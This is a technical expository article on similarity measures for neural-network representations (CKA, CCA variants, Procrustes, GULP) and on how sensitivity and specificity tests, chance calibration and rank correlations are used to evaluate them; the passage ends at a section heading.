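# Sensitivity and specificity tests for measures of representation similarity

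## Representations, similarity measures and functional behaviour

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer consists of many simple units, called neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for each input. Researchers who want to understand a network often compare activations between two layers, two moments in training, or two networks that differ only in their seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. A similarity measure condenses the comparison into one number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty such measures, and the common ones often give conflicting results.

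Two kinds of test are used to judge measures of representation similarity. A sensitivity test checks whether a measure's distance increases with changes to a layer that affect what the layer can do. A specificity test checks whether the measure distinguishes layers that differ in function from layers that differ only in ways that don't affect function, such as the random seed. Understanding both tests requires some knowledge of the measures and of what "function" means for a layer in the middle of a network.

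### From activations to a matrix

A layer's representation is the *n* × *p* matrix *X* of the activations of its *p* neurons on *n* inputs. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) focuses on the columns, treating a neuron as the vector of its responses over a dataset and a layer as the subspace that those vectors span. Two representations can have different numbers of neurons, but to be compared, their rows must refer to the same inputs in the same order.

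Two preprocessing steps are standard. The first subtracts each column's mean, so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs. A constant offset does not help the layer distinguish one input from another, and the next layer's bias term can absorb it. The second step divides the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, do this before every comparison. Without it, two layers that were identical except that one had activations twice as large would look different under any measure that subtracts one matrix from the other.

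A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, applies the same filters at every position of the image, so its response to one image is a block of *h* × *w* positions by *c* channels rather than a plain list of activations. Raghu and colleagues describe two ways of turning such blocks into a matrix. The first treats each position as a separate sample, which gives *n·h·w* rows and *c* columns. This suits comparisons of the same layer across seeds or training steps, where the positions correspond. The second flattens each block into one row of *h·w·c* numbers, and is used to compare different layers, whose positions have no natural correspondence. A third option, pooling, averages each channel over all positions, which gives *n* rows and *c* columns but discards information about where in the image anything was.

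Treating a layer's spatial positions as samples gives a matrix of a very different shape from flattening them into columns. A layer with 16 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 16,384 columns after flattening, more than the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. If each position in each image is a sample instead, the same layer has 16 columns and over ten million rows.

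Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold one vector of activations per token, so the tokens can serve as the samples. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) obtained 75,804 rows from 3,000 sentences this way.

### Three families of measure

In what follows *X* has $p_1$ columns and *Y* has $p_2$, with $p_1 \le p_2$, and both are centred.

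Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, starts from the rows. The matrix $XX^\top$ is an *n*-by-*n* table holding the dot product of every pair of inputs, and so records which inputs the layer places in similar directions. The same table exists for *Y*. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up gives $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, and a normalisation brings the result between 0 and 1:

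$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

CKA is high when pairs of inputs with similar activations in one layer also have similar activations in the other. The corresponding distance is 1 − CKA. Other kernels can replace the dot product, but Kornblith and colleagues found that a Gaussian kernel gave similar results in most of their experiments, and the linear version became the usual one. Statisticians have known linear CKA as the RV coefficient since 1976. It is still used, for instance in *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on forgetting in reinforcement learning.

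Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) starts from the columns. It looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in *X* and a weighted sum of the neurons in *Y* that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for a second such pair, at right angles to the first, and so on:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i)\quad\text{with}\quad Xw_i\perp Xw_j,\;\; Yv_i\perp Yv_j\;\text{ for all } j<i$$

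The outcome is a list of $p_1$ correlations, and a single score requires some way of averaging them. The two simplest are the mean and the mean of the squares:

$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i\rho_i,\qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i\rho_i^2$$

Both count every matched direction equally, including directions in which the activations hardly vary. Raghu and colleagues regarded many of those as noise. Their variant, SVCCA, first discards the weakest principal components, keeping enough of them to account for 99 percent of the variance, and only then applies CCA. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) kept all the directions and weighted them instead. In their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a correlation counts for more if its direction overlaps strongly with the original neurons $x_j$, the columns of *X*:

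$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle Xw_i,\;x_j\rangle|$$

For all three summaries, the distance is again one minus the score. PWCCA's weights come from *X* alone, so its value can change when the two representations are swapped.

Procrustes distance is the most literal of the three approaches. It rotates or reflects one cloud of points until it lies as nearly as possible on top of the other, and reports the squared error that is left:

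$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|Y-XQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Expanding the square in the first expression leaves only one term that depends on *Q*, $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XQ)$, so the best *Q* is the one that maximizes the trace. If $X^\top Y$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, that choice is $Q=UV^\top$, and the trace equals $\|X^\top Y\|_*$, which gives the second expression. For representations scaled to norm 1, the distance is $2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*$ and lies between 0 and 2. The second expression also makes sense when the widths differ and no square rotation exists. Klabunde and colleagues list the square root of this quantity as the measure because the root satisfies the triangle inequality, but both versions rank pairs of representations identically.

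CKA and Procrustes distance are more closely related than their descriptions suggest, because both depend on the singular values of $X^\top Y$. CKA uses the sum of their squares, while Procrustes distance uses the sum of the values themselves.

### What each measure ignores

The numbering of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so shuffling the columns should not change the score a useful measure gives. Researchers disagree about which other transformations should leave the score unchanged. The table lists the ones that do for each measure. "Rotation" includes reflections and shuffles, and an invertible linear map is any mixing of the neurons that a second mixing can undo, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others.

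| Measure | Unchanged by rotation? | Unchanged by uniform scaling? | Unchanged by any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| CCA (mean, mean squared) | yes | yes | yes |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | only after normalisation | no |

The PWCCA entry is unusual because rotating *X* preserves the correlations $\rho_i$ but can change their weights $\alpha_i$. Each weight is a sum of absolute overlaps with individual neurons, which depend on the choice of axes.

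The argument for ignoring every invertible linear map is that the next layer can undo it. Suppose a layer's activations *X* feed into a layer that computes $\sigma(XW+\beta)$. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *X* with *XA* and the weights *W* with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the output unchanged. Raghu and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that is invariant to such maps. This invariance also allows comparison between architectures whose neurons have no natural alignment.

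Kornblith and colleagues objected that the argument covers what a network could compute but not how it learns. Gradient descent moves fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the activations changes the course of training, while rotating them does not (given the usual random initial weights). They also pointed out that networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components. A measure that ignores stretching gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their largest components and to two that agree only in their smallest. This is a good argument against full linear invariance as a default, but it does not show that a measure should ignore exactly rotation and uniform scaling.

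### When a layer has more dimensions than there are inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved a theorem that raises a stronger objection to full linear invariance. Let *X* and *Y* be two representations with *n* rows and *p* columns, both of rank *n*, which requires *p* to be at least *n*. Then any measure *s* that does not change under invertible linear maps of its first argument satisfies $s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z)$ for every *Z*.

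The *n* rows of *X* are linearly independent vectors in a space of *p* dimensions, so we can add *p* − *n* rows to get an invertible square matrix $X'$. We can extend *Y* to $Y'$ in the same way. Let $A=X'^{-1}Y'$. Then *A* is invertible and $XA=Y$. The measure cannot distinguish *X* from *XA*, so it cannot distinguish *X* from *Y*. With three inputs and three neurons, for example, each input is a point in three-dimensional space, and some invertible linear map carries any three linearly independent points onto any other three, so the measure does not depend on how such points are arranged.

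As a result, every available CCA correlation equals 1, whether or not the network has learned anything. (Centring lowers the highest possible rank to *n* − 1, so in practice the problem starts one dimension earlier.) PWCCA is not fully invariant, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but its weighted average of these correlations is also 1. Vision networks reach the limit easily because their flattened layers are very wide. Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for their image networks because they had fewer images than dimensions, so their vision results cover only CKA and Procrustes distance. One remedy is to use more inputs, and Kornblith and colleagues compared architectures on the CIFAR-10 training set to give the CCA-based measures a better chance. Another is to treat positions as samples, where the comparison allows it. SVCCA's truncation also helps to the extent that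 it brings the number of dimensions well below *n*.

Measures that ignore only rotations and scaling do not collapse in this way, because a rotation preserves the distances between inputs however many neurons there are. Small samples can still affect them, however. Klabunde and colleagues cite work that recommends a debiased estimator for CKA, especially when there are fewer inputs than neurons.

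### Linear probes and function

All these measures describe the geometry of representations, which is distinct from their functional behaviour. At the final output, two networks' functional behaviour can be compared directly through their predictions or accuracy. A middle layer makes no predictions, so researchers attach a linear probe to it. They freeze the network and train a linear classifier to predict a label from each row of the representation *X*. The layer's probe accuracy for that label is the classifier's accuracy on inputs not used to train it.

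A probe can use labels other than those the network was trained on. Ding and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and probed them on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of house numbers. Probing can also reveal layers that contribute nothing. When Kornblith and colleagues made a convolutional network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, probe accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network, and more than half of the layers were nearly identical to the last as measured by CKA.

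The probe is kept linear because a linear readout is roughly what the next layer can use. A probe with enough layers could extract information that the network itself would need much more computation to reach. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, note that the usual invariances fit this picture well, since shifting or rotating the activations does not change the accuracy of a linear decoder that has an intercept and a penalty on large weights. Stretching the activations can change it, because reading a direction left with little variance requires large weights, which are penalized. Without the penalty, any invertible linear map would leave the best decoder's predictions unchanged, and CCA treats representations related by such a map as the same.

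Some similarity measures correspond exactly to the average agreement between linear readouts from two representations, *X* and *Y*. Harvey and colleagues fit the best linear readout from each representation to a random target, which is one number to predict for each input, and take the inner product of the two sets of predictions. They show that the average of this product over uncorrelated targets of equal variance, suitably normalised, is linear CKA if the fit penalises large weights and the mean squared CCA score if it penalises large outputs. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts differ little on average, but they can also differ little on average when the distance is large. These averages cover all possible targets, most of which correspond to no task of interest, so two layers can score as similar and still differ on the label that a probe tests.

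A difference in geometry does not imply a difference in function. Klabunde and colleagues stress that two networks may behave alike yet have quite different representations. If two networks behave differently, however, the representations in some layer must differ, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference in behaviour.

### The disagreement over random seeds

By 2021 researchers had several similarity measures, each with a reasonable argument behind it, but no agreement on whether two networks that differ only in their random seed learn similar representations. One would expect them to, since such networks make highly correlated predictions on inputs like those they trained on. Ding and colleagues examined five pairs of BERT models, twelve-layer language models of identical design, with a different seed for each member of a pair. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers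 of two such models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model.

Each of these results follows from a defensible choice of what to ignore, so we cannot tell from the formulas alone which to believe. Ding and colleagues therefore compared the measures with differences in accuracy, and found that CKA and PWCCA failed different tests.

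## What a sensitivity test asks and what a specificity test asks

A distance between two representations is a number on a continuous scale, but researchers usually compute it to decide whether the two are essentially the same or importantly different. Ding and colleagues treat every similarity measure as an implicit answer to that question, so we can judge a measure by its errors, as we would a medical test. A medical test can miss a disease or report one that is absent. Likewise, a measure can give a small distance to two representations that differ in function, or a large distance to two that do not.

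### The diagnostic analogy

Medical statistics uses a separate rate for each kind of error. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines sensitivity as the proportion of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity as the proportion of people without it who test negative. For a similarity measure, the condition is a functional difference, and a positive result is a verdict of "different".

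Suppose we have 100 pairs of representations and know from probe accuracy that 40 pairs differ in function and 60 do not. We compute the distance for each pair and flag the pair as different if it exceeds some threshold.

| | Flagged as different | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally different pairs | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Functionally equivalent pairs | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| All pairs | 81 | 19 | 100 |

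The sensitivity is 36/40, or 90%. The 45 flagged pairs in the second row are false alarms, so the specificity is 15/60, or 25%.

Despite its 90% sensitivity, this measure is not much better than flagging pairs at random. It flags 81 of the 100 pairs, and flagging 81 at random would on average catch 81% of the different pairs and correctly pass over 19% of the equivalent ones. The measure's "different" verdicts are also wrong in 45 of 81 cases. That proportion depends on how common functional differences are. With the same two rates and 1,000 pairs of which only 100 differ in function, the measure would flag 90 pairs correctly and 675 wrongly.

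A high sensitivity or specificity means little without the other rate, because a measure can score perfectly on one without using any information from the representations. A measure that returned "different" for every pair would have a sensitivity of 40/40 and a specificity of 0/60, while one that always returned "same" would have a sensitivity of 0/40 and a specificity of 60/60.

Real measures fall between these extremes, and the threshold determines where. Lowering it flags more pairs, so sensitivity rises or stays the same, while specificity falls or stays the same. No measure's formula contains a threshold, so Ding and colleagues took one from the data in their first experiments. They counted a change as detectable if it produced a larger distance than a change of random seed did. Their later benchmarks use rank correlation, which doesn't need a threshold.

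The analogy also requires an independent way to know which pairs really differ. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argues that the two rates should usually describe a screening test only relative to a reference standard. For representations, that standard is functional behaviour, most often probe accuracy, and any error in it will look like an error in the measure.

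### What each test varies and what it holds fixed

Ding and colleagues began with one simple test of each kind, both on BERT language models.

| | Sensitivity test | Specificity test |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The number of principal components deleted from a layer | The seed, with the depth of the layer as a yardstick |
| What stays fixed | The network, the layer and the inputs | The architecture, the training data and the inputs |
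| What a good measure does | Gives a large distance by the time probe accuracy has dropped substantially | Gives a small distance between corresponding layers |
| What counts as failure | Probe accuracy drops a lot while the distance stays below the threshold | A change of seed produces a larger distance than a large change in depth |

CKA failed the sensitivity test because probe accuracy had already fallen a long way before the CKA distance exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different seeds. PWCCA failed the specificity test, as shown by the layer 7 result described earlier.

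Neither test measures sensitivity or specificity alone in the medical sense. Each similarity measure has its own scale, so a distance of 0.3 between two seeds is large or small only relative to other distances. The specificity test compares it with distances between layers at different depths, which have different probe accuracies. A measure that returned zero for every pair would have perfect specificity in the medical sense, but it would not pass this test because the distance between layers 4 and 7 would equal the distance between the two networks' layer 7s. The sensitivity test takes its threshold from the distances between seeds, so the threshold is higher for a measure that responds strongly to the seed.

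A sensitivity test can use any change that affects a layer's function, and a specificity test can use any harmless change, with functionally different layers for comparison. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) extended both tests to image classifiers. They tested sensitivity by gradually lowering the rank of a single layer, and specificity by comparing all the layers of several networks with different initial weights.

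Researchers need to measure whether a change is harmless. Ding and colleagues first assumed that changing the seed was harmless, but later qualified this. They used 100 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same starting network, each with a different seed. The models performed about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent on one set of sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut based on shared words. The distances between the models correlated with the gaps in accuracy, more strongly under PWCCA and Procrustes than under CKA. PWCCA's strong response to the seed had counted against it in the simple specificity test, but here part of that response reflected a real difference in function.

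Some tests rely entirely on functional differences between models trained from different seeds. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark, ReSi, in which two of the tests use models that share an architecture and training dataset and differ only in seed. The measure has to track how far apart the models are in accuracy or in their individual predictions. A measure that ignored seeds would be useless there, so specificity against random initialisation is desirable only where the seed makes no functional difference.

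The sensitivity of a measure is also easy to confuse with the sensitivity of a network to perturbed inputs. Ding and colleagues trained 100 small image networks with different seeds and recorded their accuracy on photographs corrupted in 19 ways, including noise, blur and fog. A network that loses a lot of accuracy on noisy photographs is sensitive to noise, which is a defect of the network. A measure is sensitive in this experiment if its distances, computed on clean photographs, are larger between networks whose accuracies on corrupted photographs differ more. This would be a merit of the measure. The networks did vary in their accuracy on corrupted photographs, but the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between distances and accuracy differences, averaged over layers and corruptions, was only about 0.06 for both CKA and Procrustes, too low to be useful.

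### Why a list of invariances is not enough

Researchers used to choose a measure by listing the transformations it should ignore and then looking for a formula that ignored them. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, describe the methodological debate about these measures as one about invariance, and credit Ding and colleagues and Davari and colleagues (2023) with replacing axioms by experiments.

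An invariance is an exact algebraic property. If a score is invariant to renumbering the neurons, it must not change at all when we renumber them. This works for harmless changes that we can write as a formula, but we have no formula for a change of seed, because we don't know beforehand which transformation, if any, takes one training run's activations to another's. CCA's mean and mean squared scores, for example, have the broadest invariance of all these measures, yet CCA-based measures respond most strongly to a change of seed.

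A list of invariances also leaves out what a measure should respond to. A measure that returns zero for every pair satisfies every invariance but is useless. A measure that lacks an invariance may still respond too weakly to be useful. For example, CKA is not invariant to deleting a layer's small principal components, but the deletion changes the score too little to be distinguished from the variation between seeds. We can only find this out by measuring the size of the change.

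Khaous and Wisniewski object that the experimental approach tests measures against perturbations whose importance researchers have argued for rather than observed. This is only partly fair to Ding and colleagues, who measured the loss of probe accuracy but still had to choose which probe task mattered.

Both tests hold the inputs fixed, which I think is a more serious limitation. Khaous and Wisniewski compared how well speech models and simple spectral features reproduce the acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. The gap between the two was 0.0545 on average, but replacing the vowel categories with the same number of different ones changed that gap by 0.146 on average. A measure can therefore pass both tests on one set of inputs and still support a conclusion that would not hold for another set.

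### Three uses of "specificity"

Researchers use the word "specificity" for at least three different abilities, and a measure can have one without the others.

Ding and colleagues use "specificity" in the sense closest to the medical one, defining it as not responding to unimportant changes or noise. Specificity is always relative to a particular change, so a measure that barely responds to a change of seed may still respond to another harmless change. Khaous and Wisniewski support this point by citing Davari and colleagues, who showed that CKA can take arbitrary values without any material change in what a network computes.

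"Specificity" can also mean picking out the corresponding layer. In Balogh and Jelasity's specificity test, a measure should give the highest similarity to the layer at the same position, whichever network it comes from. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier used a similar check, in which the most similar layer in a second network should be the corresponding one. This check depends only on the order of the distances, so a measure can respond strongly to the seed and still pass. Suppose a measure added 0.5 to every distance between networks with different seeds. If we looked for the best match to the first network's layer 7 among the second network's layers, every distance would include the extra 0.5, so the order would not change. But distances within the first network would not include it, so the first network's layer 7 might well be closer to every other layer of its own network than to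 the second network's layer 7. The measure would identify corresponding layers correctly but fail the seed test of Ding and colleagues.

Other researchers use "specificity" to mean a measure's ability to separate networks that work differently. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models*, define it as the extent to which a comparison correctly identifies shared mechanisms while distinguishing distinct ones. On their account, a good measure gives high similarity within a family of models, or within one brain area across people, and clearly lower similarity between families or areas. This usage comes from work on brains. Wu and colleagues cite *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) for the idea, and that paper also uses the term for identifying mechanisms.

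In strict diagnostic terms, separating networks requires sensitivity as well. Suppose the 40 functionally different pairs in the worked example each join networks from two families, and the 60 equivalent pairs each join networks from the same family. To recover the families, a measure must flag the 40 pairs (sensitivity) and leave the 60 unflagged (specificity). A measure that returned "same" for every pair would have perfect specificity but would put all the networks into one group. Studies of this kind usually report a single score. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), for instance, uses several such scores, each comparing the average similarity within families to the average similarity between them. A low score doesn't show whether the measure missed real differences or exaggerated harmless ones.

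Part of the confusion comes from the choice of which result to call positive, which *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* points out is arbitrary. If "same family" is the positive result, then correctly telling two families apart counts towards specificity, and correctly matching two members of one family counts towards sensitivity. This may be why the ability to separate families came to be called specificity, but usage is inconsistent. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) reports that some measures reliably separate supervised from unsupervised versions of the same architecture, and presents this as evidence of their sensitivity. A test of whether scores divide networks into known groups is better called a "separation test", because that name does not suggest that only one of the two rates is involved.

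### What "specificity" means in the GULP paper

The ambiguity has led to at least one claim that appears to contradict Ding and colleagues outright. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, propose a distance based on linear prediction. It bounds how far the predictions from two representations can differ when a linear model with a penalty on large weights is fitted to each, whatever the target, provided the target is not too large. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the activations of the two layers for input *i*, and let $C_X$ and $C_Y$ be the covariance matrices of their neurons. The distance, estimated from *n* inputs, is

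$$d_\lambda^2(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big(x_i^\top (C_X+\lambda I)^{-1}x_j-y_i^\top (C_Y+\lambda I)^{-1}y_j\Big)^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Like CKA, GULP compares two tables of similarities between inputs, but it first rescales the directions of each representation. A direction with variance *s* enters its table with a weight proportional to $s/(s+\lambda)$. When $\lambda=0$ this weight is 1 for every direction, however little the activations vary along it, and GULP reduces to CCA. For two layers of equal width *p*, $d_0^2=2p\,(1-R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}})$. With $\lambda=0.01$, a direction of variance 0.1 has a weight of about 0.91 and a direction of variance 0.0001 a weight of about 0.01. When $\lambda$ is very large, the weights become proportional to the variances and GULP compares ordinary dot products, as CKA does, though without CKA's normalisation.

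Boix-Adserà and colleagues write that GULP achieves "the specificity of CCA and PWCCA to random initializations", but Ding and colleagues had concluded that CCA is not specific.

The experiment behind the claim, in Appendix B.9 of the GULP paper, repeats a benchmark by Ding and colleagues. Boix-Adserà and colleagues took ten BERT models with different seeds and recorded the activations of all twelve layers, which gave 120 representations. They found the representation with the highest probe accuracy, computed its distance to each of the others, and correlated these distances with the differences in probe accuracy. "Specificity" here means this rank correlation. It doesn't isolate a measure's response to the seed, because both depth and seed vary across the 120 representations. The correlation can be high because the measure responds little to the seed or because it follows depth especially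 well.

Even on this looser definition, the results in the appendix do not support the credit given to CCA. GULP with a large $\lambda$, at the opposite end of the scale from CCA, outperformed the other versions of GULP and all the other measures on the question-answering probe. When Ding and colleagues ran the same benchmark, PWCCA had a Spearman correlation of 0.763 on that probe, below Procrustes at 0.862 and CKA at 0.876.

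Another experiment in the GULP paper gives more direct evidence about seeds. Boix-Adserà and colleagues mapped the distances between all the layers of the ten BERT models. With a small $\lambda$, close to CCA, the later layers of the ten models were far apart. As $\lambda$ increased, corresponding layers moved closer together and the models lined up in order of depth. This matches Ding and colleagues' finding about CCA, so the two papers' results agree even though their wording differs.

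Boix-Adserà and colleagues also claim in the main text that GULP is more sensitive than CKA to accuracy on unfamiliar data. The appendix supports this, but for a small $\lambda$. They therefore report GULP's specificity and sensitivity at different settings of $\lambda$, and these benchmarks do not show that any one setting provides both.

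## How the tests are scored

Researchers score a measure by checking whether its distances match differences in function. They can count any distance above a threshold as a difference, or they can check whether ranking representations by distance gives the same order as ranking them by difference in accuracy.

### A threshold from a change of seed

In their simple sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of one BERT layer, starting with the smallest, and computed the distance between the original layer and each reduced version. They counted a change as detectable if this distance exceeded the average distance between networks trained from different seeds.

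Suppose a measure puts networks trained from different seeds 0.20 apart on average, and that deleting a quarter, a half and three quarters of a layer's components gives distances of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. The deletion becomes detectable when its distance exceeds 0.20, which happens somewhere between a half and three quarters. The result depends on how much probe accuracy the layer has lost by that point. The measure does well if accuracy has fallen from 80 to 79 percent, and badly if it has fallen from 80 to 65 percent.

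The average distance between seeds is a lenient threshold. If the distances are spread evenly around it, about half of all changes of seed exceed it, so the measure's specificity against the seed is only about 50 percent. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the seed distances would raise that to 95 percent, but a deletion would have to be larger to count as detected. A measure that detects damage too late under the average threshold would detect it no sooner under the stricter one.

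### A threshold from chance agreement

A different threshold comes from asking how similar two representations would look if they had nothing to do with each other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate this by shuffling. They keep *X* fixed, put the rows of *Y* in random order so that each input's activations in *X* now sit beside some other input's activations in *Y*, and compute the similarity again. Repeating this *K* times gives *K* chance scores. They pool these with the observed score and take as critical value $c_\alpha$ the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ from the bottom. Their synthetic experiments use *K* = 200 and $\alpha$ = 0.05, which makes $c_\alpha$ the 191st of 201 scores. The calibrated score is

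$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_\alpha}{s_{\max}-c_\alpha},\;0\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest value the measure can take, usually 1. If the critical value is 0.40, an observed similarity of 0.70 becomes 0.50, and anything up to 0.40 becomes 0. The method also gives a p-value: one plus the number of chance scores at least as high as the observed one, divided by *K* + 1.

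Calibration is necessary because unrelated representations do not score zero. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two unrelated layers of *d* neurons each, all independent and with variance 1. On *n* inputs, the squared norm of the layers' cross-covariance matrix, which is the numerator of CKA up to a constant, has an expected value of $d^2/(n-1)$. If the activations are Gaussian, the expected value of the matching denominator is roughly $d(n+d)/(n-1)$, so CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. For 768 neurons, the width of the larger BERT models that Ding and colleagues used, CKA is about 0.07 with 10,000 inputs but 0.60 with 512. Real layers concentrate their variance in a few components and so behave as if they had fewer neurons, which makes the chance level lower but still above zero.

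Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. This raises the chance level further, because the highest of many chance scores tends to grow with the number of comparisons. Calibrating each pair of layers separately does not correct for this. Gröger and colleagues instead apply the same shuffle to all the layers of the second network, recompute the maximum each time, and compare the observed maximum with the distribution of the shuffled ones.

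The correction can change a conclusion. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the claim that the representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, using 204 pairs of models and 1,024 images with captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, converted to a similarity, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For a measure that counts only shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85.

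Recording too few neurons lowers measured similarity, whereas using too few inputs inflates it. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) examines the case where researchers can record only a sample of a larger population of neurons, as in brain experiments. The input-by-input table $XX^\top$ computed from the sample has different principal directions from the table for the whole population, and the weaker directions become mixed with one another. This misalignment lowers both CKA and CCA (which Kang and colleagues restrict to the ten strongest components). In one simulation, the two populations were identical, so the true similarity was 1, but the measured similarity was well below 1 when the sample was small.

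Sampling can reverse the ranking of two models. Kang and colleagues built one model that matched a simulated brain mainly on its three strongest components and another that matched it on the next three. The second had the higher true CCA score, but the first scored higher with 30 neurons and 200 stimuli. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) lists the ratio of neurons to inputs and the sampling of neurons among the known sources of bias. Researchers can record every neuron in a layer of an artificial network, so the number of inputs is usually the bigger concern there.

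A sensitivity test requires the seed threshold, and the chance threshold cannot replace it. Suppose the CKA distance is 0.10 between two seeds and 0.90 between unrelated representations, and that deleting components from a layer produces a distance of 0.50. The damaged layer is much further from the original than another seed would be, yet far more similar to it than chance would explain. The chance threshold matters when someone claims that two networks have learned something in common.

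Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped inputs need restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping. This applies when tokens or image positions are treated as samples. Tokens from one sentence are related to each other, so shuffling them one by one would break up the grouping by sentence as well as the link between the two networks.

### Comparing two orderings

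Ding and colleagues used rank correlation for their later benchmarks. The procedure needs a distance *d* and a function *f* that assigns each representation a number, such as its probe accuracy.

1. Collect a set *S* of representations that differ in one or more respects, such as seed and depth.
2. Choose a reference *A* from the set, normally the representation with the highest accuracy.
3. For every representation *B* in the set, compute the accuracy gap $|f(A)-f(B)|$ and the distance $d(A,B)$.
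4. Compute the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances.

Here is an example with four representations besides the reference.

| Representation | Accuracy gap | Distance | Rank by gap | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B_1$ | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| $B_2$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 1 |
| $B_3$ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3 | 3 |
| $B_4$ | 0.30 | 0.60 | 4 | 4 |

Kendall's tau counts pairs. Four representations form six pairs, and in five of them the representation with the larger gap also has the larger distance. Only $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the wrong way round, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the differences $\delta_i$ between the two ranks of each of the *m* representations. Without ties,

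$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i\delta_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\,(1+1+0+0)}{4\times 15}=0.80$$

Misplacing this pair is a specificity error. $B_1$ performs almost exactly as well as the reference, as the same layer from another seed might, yet the measure places it three times as far from the reference as $B_2$, which has lost more accuracy. The distance of 0.30 mostly reflects differences that did not affect the probe's accuracy.

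A sensitivity error can produce the same scores. If the distances were 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.40, the measure would order $B_1$ and $B_2$ correctly but put $B_4$, the most damaged representation, closer to the reference than $B_3$. Tau would again be 0.67 and rho 0.80, so we can't tell from either score which kind of error the measure made.

The rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so we can compare measures with different scales. Chance calibration leaves the rank correlation unchanged if every comparison has the same critical value and no score falls below it. Calibration can change the order when the layers differ in width, because their chance levels then differ too.

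Ignoring magnitudes also penalizes a measure as much for swapping two nearly equal gaps as for swapping two very different ones at the same ranks. Some of the small gaps are noise, so even an ideal measure would get some of these pairs wrong. For example, if a probe is right 80 percent of the time on 1,000 test examples, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between $B_1$ and the reference.

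The score also changes in large steps when the set is small. With four representations and no ties, rho can change only in steps of 0.2, so the highest score below 1 is 0.80. Khaous and Wisniewski make this point about rank correlations computed over the pairwise distances between a few categories. Five categories give ten distances and a step of about 0.012, and four of their models have the same correlation. The main benchmarks of Ding and colleagues contain 70 to 140 representations, so their steps are negligible.

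### Why the most accurate representation is the reference

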